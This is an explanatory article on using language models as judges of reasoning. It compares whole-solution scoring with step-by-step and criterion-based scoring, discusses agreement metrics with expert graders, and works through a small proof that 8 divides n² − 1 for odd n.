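# Grading reasoning with a language model: scoring the whole or the parts, and keeping format out of the score

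## What does a language model do when it grades reasoning?

A language model that grades reasoning is given a problem and a worked solution and rates how good the working is. Researchers call such a model a judge, and most papers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge". The solution may come from a student or, more often in recent research, from another language model. Judges mark solutions to mathematical benchmarks, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and supply the reward signal when developers train a model to reason better. Researchers began using them because expert graders are slow and expensive, and no simple program can check a written proof or a legal opinion against an answer key.

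A judge can give one score to the whole solution, or it can score the parts separately, and a rule then combines those scores. Either way, the solution's layout (numbered steps, headings, or one block of prose) may change the score even when the reasoning stays the same.

### Inputs and outputs

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in mathematics. The judge receives the problem and the candidate solution. It may also receive a reference solution, which is known to be correct, and a marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on that problem. The paper calls the setting with both additions "Full" and the setting with neither "Blind". Grades run from 0 to 7, the scale used in major competitions.

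Marking schemes can be detailed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scheme has four checkpoints worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. It caps the total at 5 if a key lemma is flawed, and it lists remarks that earn no points, such as merely naming a theorem.

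The grade is generated text. A program pastes the inputs into a prompt, the model writes a reply, and the program searches the reply for a number. Ospanov and colleagues reproduce three grading prompts that require different replies. The prompt from MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, requires points and a reason under each heading of the marking scheme. ProofAutoGrader's requires a written justification followed by one number between two tags. ProofGrader's requires a score, a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors.

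The same arrangement works outside mathematics. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) graded German law exams with GPT-5.4-mini as the main judge. The model received the task, a reference solution and the candidate's text, and returned scores on ten dimensions, including issue identification, the application of legal rules to the facts, and organisation. The scores were added to give a total out of 100, which a table converted to the German scale of 0 to 18.

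### A running example

The example throughout is a small theorem: if n is an odd integer, then 8 divides n² − 1. The marking scheme has three criteria and a maximum of 7 points.

- Factoring, 3 points: write n = 2k + 1 and obtain n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
- Evenness, 3 points: prove that k(k + 1) is even.
- Conclusion, 1 point: combine the two facts to get divisibility by 8.

Here are five solutions.

Version A, in numbered steps:

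1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. One of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m.
4. Hence n² − 1 = 4 · 2m = 8m, and 8 divides n² − 1.

Version B, in one unlabelled paragraph:

> Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). One of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m. Hence n² − 1 = 4 · 2m = 8m, and 8 divides n² − 1.

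Version C, with the evenness fact proved after its use:

> Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). The product k(k + 1) is even, as shown below, so 8 divides n² − 1. To see that k(k + 1) is even, note that one of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even.

Version D, numbered, with the evenness fact never justified:

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k.
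2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. The product k(k + 1) is even.
4. Hence 8 divides n² − 1.

Version E, with the evenness fact derived from the conclusion:

> Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). The product k(k + 1) is even, as shown below, so 8 divides n² − 1. Since 8 divides n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), dividing by 4 shows that k(k + 1) is even.

Versions A, B and C deserve 7. A and B differ only in layout. C proves evenness last, but the proof doesn't rely on anything it is meant to support. D deserves 4. It earns the points for factoring and for the conclusion but loses all three for evenness, because its third step asserts evenness without the proof the scheme requires. The discussion of changed order covers the score for E, which reads almost word for word like C.

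### Answer, reasoning and trace

All five versions reach the same true result, that 8 divides n² − 1, so a grader that looked only at the result could not tell them apart. Many benchmarks still grade only the result, because their problems have a short answer that a program can check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper on the current MathArena platform, describes one such procedure. A parser extracts the final answer and compares it with the true one, a language model also checks it, and people review the disagreements, which are fewer than 1% of answers. This works well for checking final answers, but it does not assess how the solver reached them.

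Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often right answers come with bad reasoning in a setting where a program can check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters, about the size of the 2019 model GPT-2) on synthetic school arithmetic problems. Their checker verified that each step used only quantities already defined, took the inputs that the problem prescribes, and did the arithmetic correctly. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. Over half of that invalid working passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The 31.6% figure can't be assumed to hold for today's large models, which are far bigger and trained quite differently. But the experiment shows that a model can reach correct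 answers through invalid working even when every training example was sound.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, and significantly worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. This is a good reason to ask a judge for its rationales and to read some of them.

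"The reasoning" can also mean two texts. One is the final write-up that the solver hands in, such as versions A to E. The other is the raw reasoning trace, which a model generates while working on the problem. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes how traces differ from write-ups in that they branch, backtrack, repeat subgoals and contain speculation that may never be resolved. In the running example, a model might try n = 7 and n = 9, compute 48 and 80, generate the guess that 16 always divides n² − 1, and then drop it after computing that n = 3 gives 8.

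A false claim left standing in a write-up is an error, but in a trace the solver may withdraw it two lines later. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that a single score for the step can't show whether the claim was withdrawn. The ProofAutoGrader prompt tells the grader not to deduct points for abandoned attempts if the submission ends in a complete and correct proof.

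### Four qualities of a step

Lee and Hockenmaier surveyed the many criteria researchers have used to judge reasoning steps and grouped them into four. These four are independent, though a single step can fail several. Each is easiest to understand from an example step that fails only that one.

A step is factual if it agrees with the problem statement or with reliable sources. Suppose the question is whether Einstein was born before 1900, and a document supplied with it gives his birth year as 1879. A step that gives the year as 1789 is false, even though the rest of the reasoning is valid and the answer is correct.

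A step is valid if it contains no logical error. Simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes is invalid, even though the numbers come from the problem, the result is correct and the solution depends on it.

A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. The survey's example of a failure is a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing before it explains the 42. The step is incoherent even if the 42 is correct and a reader could work it out from the problem. Shuffling the steps of a good solution produces the same fault.

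Utility measures whether the step helps to reach the answer. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 5, 6 and 7. Adding 5 and 7 is useful because it gives 12, and then 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Adding 5 and 6 is also correct arithmetic, but no combination of the remaining 4, 7 and 11 makes 24.

These qualities alone don't determine a grade. The third step of version D is true, follows from facts about integers that any reader knows, and is necessary for the proof. Whether it is acceptable without a reason depends on how much a solver may take for granted, and Lee and Hockenmaier report that human annotators disagree significantly about this. Here the marking scheme settles the question by assigning three points to the missing justification, and a judge without the scheme would have to guess.

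### Measuring agreement with experts

To find out whether a judge grades well, researchers compare its scores with experts' scores for the same solutions. They use several measures, which can give very different results. For example, if experts give five proofs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and a judge gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even though the judge scores every proof two points higher than the experts do.

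| Measure | Definition | Result for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of solutions with identical scores | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | Share of solutions where the scores differ by at most 1 | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 2 points |
| Signed bias | Average of judge's score minus expert's score | +2 points |
| Pearson correlation, r | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line (1 is perfect) | 1.00 |
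| Cohen's kappa, κ | Exact agreement, corrected for chance | −0.14 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | The same idea, but a miss counts by the square of its size | 0.50 |

The judge's scores correlate perfectly with the experts' even though each one is two points too high, because correlation ignores a constant shift. If 5 is the pass mark, the experts pass one proof and the judge passes three.

Kappa (κ) equals (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of exact agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each score. Suppose experts give 0 to eight proofs out of ten, and a judge gives 0 to all ten without reading them. Exact match is 80%, but the rate expected by chance is also 80%, so κ is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between exact match and kappa "kappa deflation". The paper also warns against taking a judge's agreement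 with itself as a sign of quality, since it found judges that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but were severely biased towards one position in a pair of answers.

Plain kappa counts scores of 6 and 7 as the same degree of disagreement as scores of 0 and 7. This is too harsh for a points scale, so studies of proof grading often use weighted kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests a judge first with correlation and then with kappa. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports mean absolute error and signed bias alongside correlation, and the signed bias shows whether a judge scores too generously.

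Some language models grade too generously. Ma and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, both since superseded, the same reference solutions and marking schemes. The models had similar values of Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings (0.479 for GPT-4o and 0.502 for o3). But GPT-4o scored 1.82 points too high on average, while o3's bias was almost exactly zero. GPT-4o landed within one point of the experts 39.7% of the time, and o3 did so 76.5% of the time. Judges can also be too harsh. In the Full setting, Ospanov and colleagues measured a bias of +1.37 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview (r = 0.57) and −0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode on (r = 0.66).

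Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely a judge can be expected to match their grades. The two annotators in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave identical scores to 58% of solutions and came within one point on 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Graders in law disagree much more. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 18. Given that spread, the agreement between Nagl and colleagues' own judge and human graders (r of 0.76 and κ of 0.60) looks better than the same figures would for olympiad proofs.

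A uniform bias is easy to subtract and doesn't change the ranking. A bias that favours some solutions over others is more worrying because it can. *Beyond Benchmarks* makes this point about comparing models. A noisy measure that treats all models alike still ranks them correctly in expectation, but an accurate measure that favours some models can rank them wrongly. An average can hide this kind of bias. When Ma and colleagues took away o3's reference solution and marking scheme, its overall bias rose to +0.92, but it overscored the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by 1.7 points. Similarly, if a judge that favours numbered steps gives 6 points to version D, the incomplete proof, and 5 to version B, the complete one, its average bias over the pair is zero even though it has ranked them in the wrong order.

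## How does scoring a whole solution differ from scoring its parts?

A judge can score a solution as a whole, step by step, or against each criterion in the marking scheme, and it can rate the criteria in separate calls or all in one. These four procedures can give the same solution different scores.

### Four ways to grade version D

Version D of the running example asserts that k(k + 1) is even without proving it, and deserves 4 points out of 7.

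In whole-solution scoring, the judge reads D alongside the marking scheme and replies with one number. A judge that notices the gap and follows the scheme will reply 4. If the judge replies 6, you can't tell from the score whether it missed the gap or considered it minor.

**Step scoring.** The judge gives a verdict on each of D's four numbered steps. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, and step 4 follows from step 3, so the result depends on whether the judge accepts step 3 without a proof. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained models to work through a solution in one long reply and label each step correct or incorrect. Other models return a probability for each step. The marking scheme assigns no points to steps, so turning these verdicts into a grade requires another rule.

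**Criterion scoring in separate calls** sends D to the judge three times, each time with one criterion. The judge should find that D meets the factoring criterion (3 points), fails the evenness criterion (0 points) and meets the conclusion criterion (1 point), for a total of 4. When it rates the conclusion, its prompt contains neither the evenness criterion nor its verdict on that criterion.

**Criterion scoring in one call.** The judge receives D once with all three criteria and returns three verdicts. The total should again be 4, but because the judge gives the verdicts together, one can affect another. After failing D on evenness, it might also withhold the conclusion point, for a total of 3. Or it might accept the evenness claim because it found the factoring good, for a total of 7.

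Criteria don't correspond one-to-one with steps. D's factoring criterion covers both steps 1 and 2. Version B has no marked steps, but the same three criteria apply to it unchanged. To score it by step, someone would first have to divide the paragraph into steps.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a judge estimates the probability that each of D's steps is correct as 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97. Four common rules combine these probabilities into one result. A fifth rule combines verdicts on criteria instead, and in this example the verdicts are 1, 0 and 1, with weights of 3, 3 and 1.

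| Rule | Formula | Result for D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.825 |
| Minimum | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.40 |
| Product | p₁ × … × pₙ | about 0.36 |
| Position of the first error | smallest k with pₖ < 0.5 | step 3 |
| Normalised weighted sum | Σ wᵢpᵢ / (sum of the positive weights) | 4/7, about 0.57 |

Averaging step scores treats an error as a local fault that leaves the other steps intact. On a 7-point scale, D's mean of 0.825 would become 5.8 points, because three good steps outweigh the gap. This suits proofs poorly because most steps in a failed solution are usually fine. In PRM800K, a large set of human verdicts on solution steps, only 14.2% of solutions reach the right answer, yet 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*).

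Taking the minimum of the step scores gives a solution the score of its worst step. One bad step is enough to make the score low, and a proof with one gap can score the same as a proof with five.

The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score. The product is exact if each number is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. If the judge rates each step on its own, the product is exact only when errors are independent. If errors may be dependent, the probability that D is entirely correct could be anywhere from 0.30 (one minus the sum of the four error probabilities) to 0.40 (the probability that the weakest step is correct).

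The product of the step scores also falls as solutions get longer. Ten steps scored at 0.97 each give 0.74, and twenty give 0.54, even though each step is just as likely to be correct. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias but found that using the product or the minimum step score made little difference in their tests. When their model picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts at each problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

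These rules can also make the score depend on layout. If D's writer spread the same algebra over four extra lines, each scoring 0.97, the mean would rise from 0.825 to 0.90, the product would fall from 0.36 to 0.32, and the minimum would stay at 0.40.

Reporting the position of the first error suits arguments in which everything after a mistake depends on it. This method gives a location instead of a grade, and it needs a cut-off score below which a step counts as an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5, as in the table. With a cut-off of 0.35, D would have no error.

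Graders usually combine scores on separate criteria with a normalised weighted sum, in which good features have positive weights and faults can have negative ones. This rule assumes that each criterion earns or loses its points independently of the rest. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, sets out the principle that each criterion should test one thing and be scored independently of the others. This is hard to achieve in a proof, because later claims depend on earlier ones.

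### When one impression affects every score

Human raters often let their general impression of a piece of work influence how they rate its separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A fluent, well-organised proof might earn credit for rigour it lacks. When a grader gives only one score for the whole solution, nobody can detect the effect from that score, because there are no separate ratings to compare.

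*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in language models that scored several traits of each essay, but left unresolved how the models compare with people. On one essay set, the models' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human values depended heavily on the calibration, however. The same raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the researchers calibrated them without the models.

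Separate calls are meant to limit this effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give this as their reason for using them by default. A related problem is that a judge's verdict on a criterion can change when it rates all the criteria together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts from separate calls with their verdicts from a single call. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria, but all of its verdicts matched on only 36% of conversations, because a long list of criteria offers many chances for one verdict to change. On a dataset with just three criteria, as in the running example, all three scores matched for only 41% of samples.

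Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a run with a different random seed. Changing the order of the criteria could also reverse a verdict.

The researchers then trained the models to match their own separate-call verdicts when rating everything at once. The share of samples where all verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B on science questions, but didn't rise for Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations. The training makes a judge more consistent, but it can't correct mistakes the judge makes in separate calls.

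Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more than scoring them all in one, though Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost grows far less than the number of requests. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both modes, with identical wording for each criterion. They mainly asked whether cheaper classifiers could replace these judges, and the answer was the same in both modes. The next section covers how well each mode agrees with expert graders.

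### What the parts can miss

A list of criteria directs the judge's attention, so it can also lead the judge to ignore whatever the list omits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes this as inevitable. The judge may miss contradictions, for example. Suppose a solution assumes k is even when it proves the evenness claim, but odd when it draws the conclusion. Each passage might satisfy its own criterion, while no criterion covers whether the two are consistent.

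Errors on different criteria can also cancel out in the total. In one set of chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that every judge scored replies too high on being understandable and too low on using the knowledge supplied. Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, passed 90.3% of replies on the first criterion and 37.5% on the second, while human raters passed 68.1% and 58.3%. With equal weights, Jev's average total would be almost exactly right, even though both parts were wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

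A judge that scores criteria separately can give false credit when they depend on one another. Version E is circular because it derives the evenness claim from the conclusion. A judge that looks only for an argument that k(k + 1) is even will find one and may award the 3 points. It may then award the conclusion point too, because the conclusion cites the evenness claim.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied a similar problem in rewards for training models. A plain weighted sum can add points for one criterion even when the solution fails another on which it depends. Their method, GEAR, records these dependencies in a graph and reduces the dependent score. With one prerequisite j, the adjusted score for criterion i is

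qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ),

where λ is the share of the score that survives if the prerequisite fails completely. The default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one.

If evenness is a strong prerequisite for D's conclusion, the conclusion earns only 0.2 of its point and D's total falls from 4 to 3.2. Whether that is an improvement depends on the marking scheme. The scheme here awards the conclusion point separately, so the reduction would be a false penalty. GEAR wouldn't reliably catch version E either. It builds one graph from the question and the criteria and uses it for every solution, so the graph can't show whether a particular solution is circular. The judge still has to detect the circularity when it rates evenness, or the scheme needs a criterion that forbids circular reasoning.

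Step scoring has the opposite weakness, since it can penalize one mistake many times. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solver who calculates x = 2 when the right value is 3, and then does valid algebra with the wrong value. If this happens at the third of ten steps, a judge that marks only the miscalculation as wrong counts nine steps as correct, while a judge that also rejects every later step counts only two. *AutoPRM* (2024) used the harsher convention. Its annotators looked for the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect.

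### PRM800K and ProcessBench

Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem in most of PRM800K by having labellers stop at the first incorrect step. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading.

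The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution and learns from whether the final answer is right. Both started from GPT-4, now long superseded. For each question from a set of recent science and mathematics exams, each model chose the best of 100 solutions. The process model's choices were correct 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. The two had different training data, which could explain part of the gap, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions.

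ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve models to problems from school arithmetic to olympiad level. The judge must return the index of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. For version D the expected reply is 2, the index of the third step, because ProcessBench counts a missing but necessary justification as an error. The PRM800K instructions are more lenient on this point, because they let labellers accept a correct and reasonable step that is easy to verify. A labeller who followed them might well have passed D's third step.

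Experts also find it difficult to locate the first error. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level expertise, and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so their benchmark leaves out many of the cases where the first error is most debatable. Among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a source of olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones.

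ProcessBench's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that calls every solution correct gets b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is 0. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Khalifa and colleagues later found that changing a few words of the instructions could move a judge's F1 by 3 to 4 points on the two hardest subsets. Some judges also started solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution.

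Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to school arithmetic problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems contained at least one wrong step.

### Hiding the later steps

A judge on ProcessBench sees the complete solution before it decides where the first error is. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish this from a procedure in which the judge rates a single step, seeing only that step, the question and the steps before it. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) developed that procedure, Causal Stepwise Evaluation (CaSE), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*. To grade version D, the judge would rate step 1 first, then step 2 with step 1 as context, and so on. It would rate step 3 without seeing that the solution goes on to reach a true conclusion.

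The purpose is to keep later steps from affecting the verdict on earlier ones. A judge given the whole solution may accept an early flaw because the solution turned out well, or because a later step makes an unexplained claim seem natural. In D, the correct result in step 4 could make the gap in step 3 look harmless.

To test CaSE, Do and colleagues took 100 solutions from each of two existing datasets, one of school arithmetic and one of harder mathematics. Half of the solutions in each set were flawed. Three specialists in mathematics education labelled every step for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps). The correctness labels came from the datasets. Seven judges then rated the steps, both with CaSE and with the entire solution in view. The judges were Phi-3.5-mini, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5 in three sizes,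 Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. Their average agreement with the human labels was as follows.

| Dataset and quality | Entire solution visible | Only earlier steps visible |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic: correctness | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| School arithmetic: relevance | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| School arithmetic: coherence | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Harder mathematics: correctness | 73.5% | 90.7% |
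| Harder mathematics: relevance | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Harder mathematics: coherence | 81.7% | 84.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in correctness. The gains in relevance and coherence, the qualities that CaSE was designed to measure, are small, and some judges did worse on them. The gain in correctness is about half as large in macro-F1, which gives good and bad steps equal weight, as it is in accuracy. For Qwen3-32B on the harder problems, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 95.9% while macro-F1 fell from 82.3% to 80.6%.

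Weaker judges generally benefited most. On school arithmetic, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy at judging correctness rose from 59.2% to 85.6%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 90.3% to 92.7%. GPT-4o still gained 10 points on the harder problems, so current judges might benefit when the mathematics is difficult enough. Some of the gain may come from giving the judge one step at a time, even if it can also see the later steps.

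Hiding the later steps also causes a problem when a solution uses a claim before proving it. Versions C and E are identical up to the words "as shown below, so 8 divides n² − 1". At that point a CaSE judge has seen no proof that k(k + 1) is even, so it would probably mark the step as incoherent in both versions, although C is a sound proof. It might then accept the final sentence in both, because E's final sentence follows from a claim made earlier. C and E could therefore get the same score, and only a judge that reads the whole argument can see that E's proof, unlike C's, depends on its own conclusion.

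## Does whole or part-by-part scoring agree better with expert graders?

Some published comparisons favor whole scoring and others favor part-by-part scoring, but most of them vary more than the scoring method. A judge that scores by criterion usually also has a marking scheme, while a judge that gives one overall score often has only a general description of good and bad work. If the criterion judge agrees better with experts, the marking scheme may be the reason. The most informative comparisons therefore give both judges the same marking scheme or description.

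### The same criteria, in one call or several

Rao and Callison-Burch made the most closely matched comparison, because they gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash equally detailed criteria in separate calls and in a single call. The models graded 1,021 human-rated texts, including students' chemistry answers, learner essays, chatbot replies and dialogues.

With nine sets of texts and three judges, there were 27 comparisons between the two modes. In 16 of them the modes were about equally accurate, meaning that a 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed within 5 percentage points of zero. Seven were inconclusive, and each mode was more accurate in two of the other four. Rating the whole rubric at once raised Luna's accuracy on the learner essays by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's accuracy on answers to Reddit questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's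 accuracy on assistant replies by 4.5. Only the two essay gains were significant in the researchers' main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

Luna was more accurate overall on the essays when it saw the whole rubric, and it also scored them less harshly. On a five-level scale, its scores were 1.05 levels too low on average with the whole rubric, compared with 1.28 in separate calls. Its accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. In neither mode did the models match the human scores nearly as often as the human raters matched one another. In separate calls, Luna gave the human score for 14.1% of the essay criteria and Gemini did so for 29.8%, while individual human raters matched their colleagues' rounded average 51.4% of the time.

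Of the nine sets, the chemistry answers most resemble graded reasoning. On these answers, the modes were about equally accurate on average for every judge, but many individual grades differed between modes. Luna graded 33 of the 121 answers more accurately in separate calls and 30 more accurately with the whole rubric. This fits the earlier finding that a judge's verdicts change when it is given the criteria together, though here the changes raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it.

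Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so they look like poor value if accuracy is the only aim. The researchers ran the two modes eight days apart, and a provider can update a model without changing its name, so some of the small differences may come from an update rather than the mode. Both modes return a verdict on each criterion, so the comparison can't show whether one overall score would agree with the raters equally well.

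### Dividing the answer or dividing the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares an overall verdict with a verdict built from parts, though on a simpler task than grading a proof. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that is correct but omits something in the reference counts as partly supported.

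Zhang wrote four prompts, each used in a single call. The first, the holistic prompt, asks for an overall verdict based on correctness, completeness and two other qualities. The second tells the judge to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference, which resembles step scoring. The third tells it to list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers them, which resembles criterion scoring. The fourth asks for both lists.

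The table gives the range of accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, all since superseded. Each dataset has 400 candidate answers to 200 questions. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions, while the faulty answers in ASQA and QAMPARI are incomplete.

| What the judge does | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an overall verdict | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
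| Lists the candidate's claims | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| Lists the reference's claims | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Lists both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

On ASQA, an overall verdict does better than checking the candidate's claims one by one, but worse than checking for each of the reference's claims. For example, one question concerns the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution, and the reference covers both its passage and its ratification. A candidate gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A judge that lists the candidate's claims confirms that single claim and doesn't check for what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers this way, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims instead.

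Version D of the running example has the same kind of fault. It never proves that k(k + 1) is even, but every statement in it is true, so a judge that checks the statements one by one may find nothing wrong. A judge that starts from the marking scheme has to look for that proof.

Listing the candidate's claims worked better on TruthfulQA, where the judge has to detect a contradiction. It was at least as accurate as the overall verdict for every judge, and significantly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a fourth judge that Zhang tested with only those two prompts.

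The prompts were of similar length and detail, but the holistic one mentioned completeness and the main prompt for listing the candidate's claims did not. To check whether this explained the result, Zhang added a request for completeness to the claim-listing prompt. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. The form of the reply seems to matter as well, since Opus 4.6 scored 80% when it received the holistic instructions but had to fill in lists of claims.

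No expert graded these answers. Zhang built the labels mechanically, using the reference as the complete answer and half of its content as the incomplete one. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the incomplete ASQA answers seemed acceptable, and the order of the methods reversed. Against these hand labels, listing the candidate's claims gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts, the overall verdict 52 or 53, and listing the reference's claims 50 to 52. The gaps are too small to show which method is best, but the reversal shows that the ranking depends on whether the graders penalise omissions.

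Graders of proofs usually have a marking scheme, which favours dividing the scheme rather than the solution. However, this may wrongly penalise a solver who takes a different route. For example, someone could prove the theorem in the running example by factoring n² − 1 as (n − 1)(n + 1) and noting that both factors are even and one of them is divisible by 4. This proof is complete, but it never mentions k(k + 1), so a judge that checks for each claim in the reference proof might give it no points for showing that k(k + 1) is even.

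### Reference solutions and marking schemes for proofs

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) accounts for different ways of solving a problem by collecting many correct solutions from an online forum. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro (now superseded), groups these by approach and picks the group most similar to the solution being graded. It then breaks the reference solution into main steps, divides 7 points among them and grades the solution against this rubric.

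They compared this five-step procedure with a single call that contained only the problem, the solution and a general scale from "no progress" to "perfect". An intermediate version added a similar reference solution but no rubric. One test set came from MathArena and had expert grades from 0 to 7. The other had 90 solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, which the researchers graded on four levels and converted to the same scale.

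| What the judge has | MathArena: mean absolute error | MathArena: within one point | Shortlist: mean absolute error | Shortlist: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scale only | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Reference solution | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Reference and plain rubric | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| Reference and rubric weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 67% | 1.19 | 69% |
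| Reference and rubric of intermediate results | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |

The single call did poorly. A program that gave every MathArena solution the most common grade would have come within one point of the experts 56% of the time. Adding the reference solution alone reduced the error on MathArena by only 0.05 points, and adding the plain rubric reduced it by another 0.78. On the shortlist problems, the reductions were 0.18 and 0.32.

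This is strong evidence for problem-specific rubrics, but weaker evidence for scoring in parts. The two arms had very unequal instructions, since only the five-step procedure included a list of what earns points on the problem. That procedure also ends with a single call in which the judge reads the whole solution, matches its correct and incorrect parts to the rubric and decides on one grade. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test separate calls for each part of the rubric. To check whether the extra computation could explain the gain, they averaged repeated grades from the single-call arm and found no consistent improvement.

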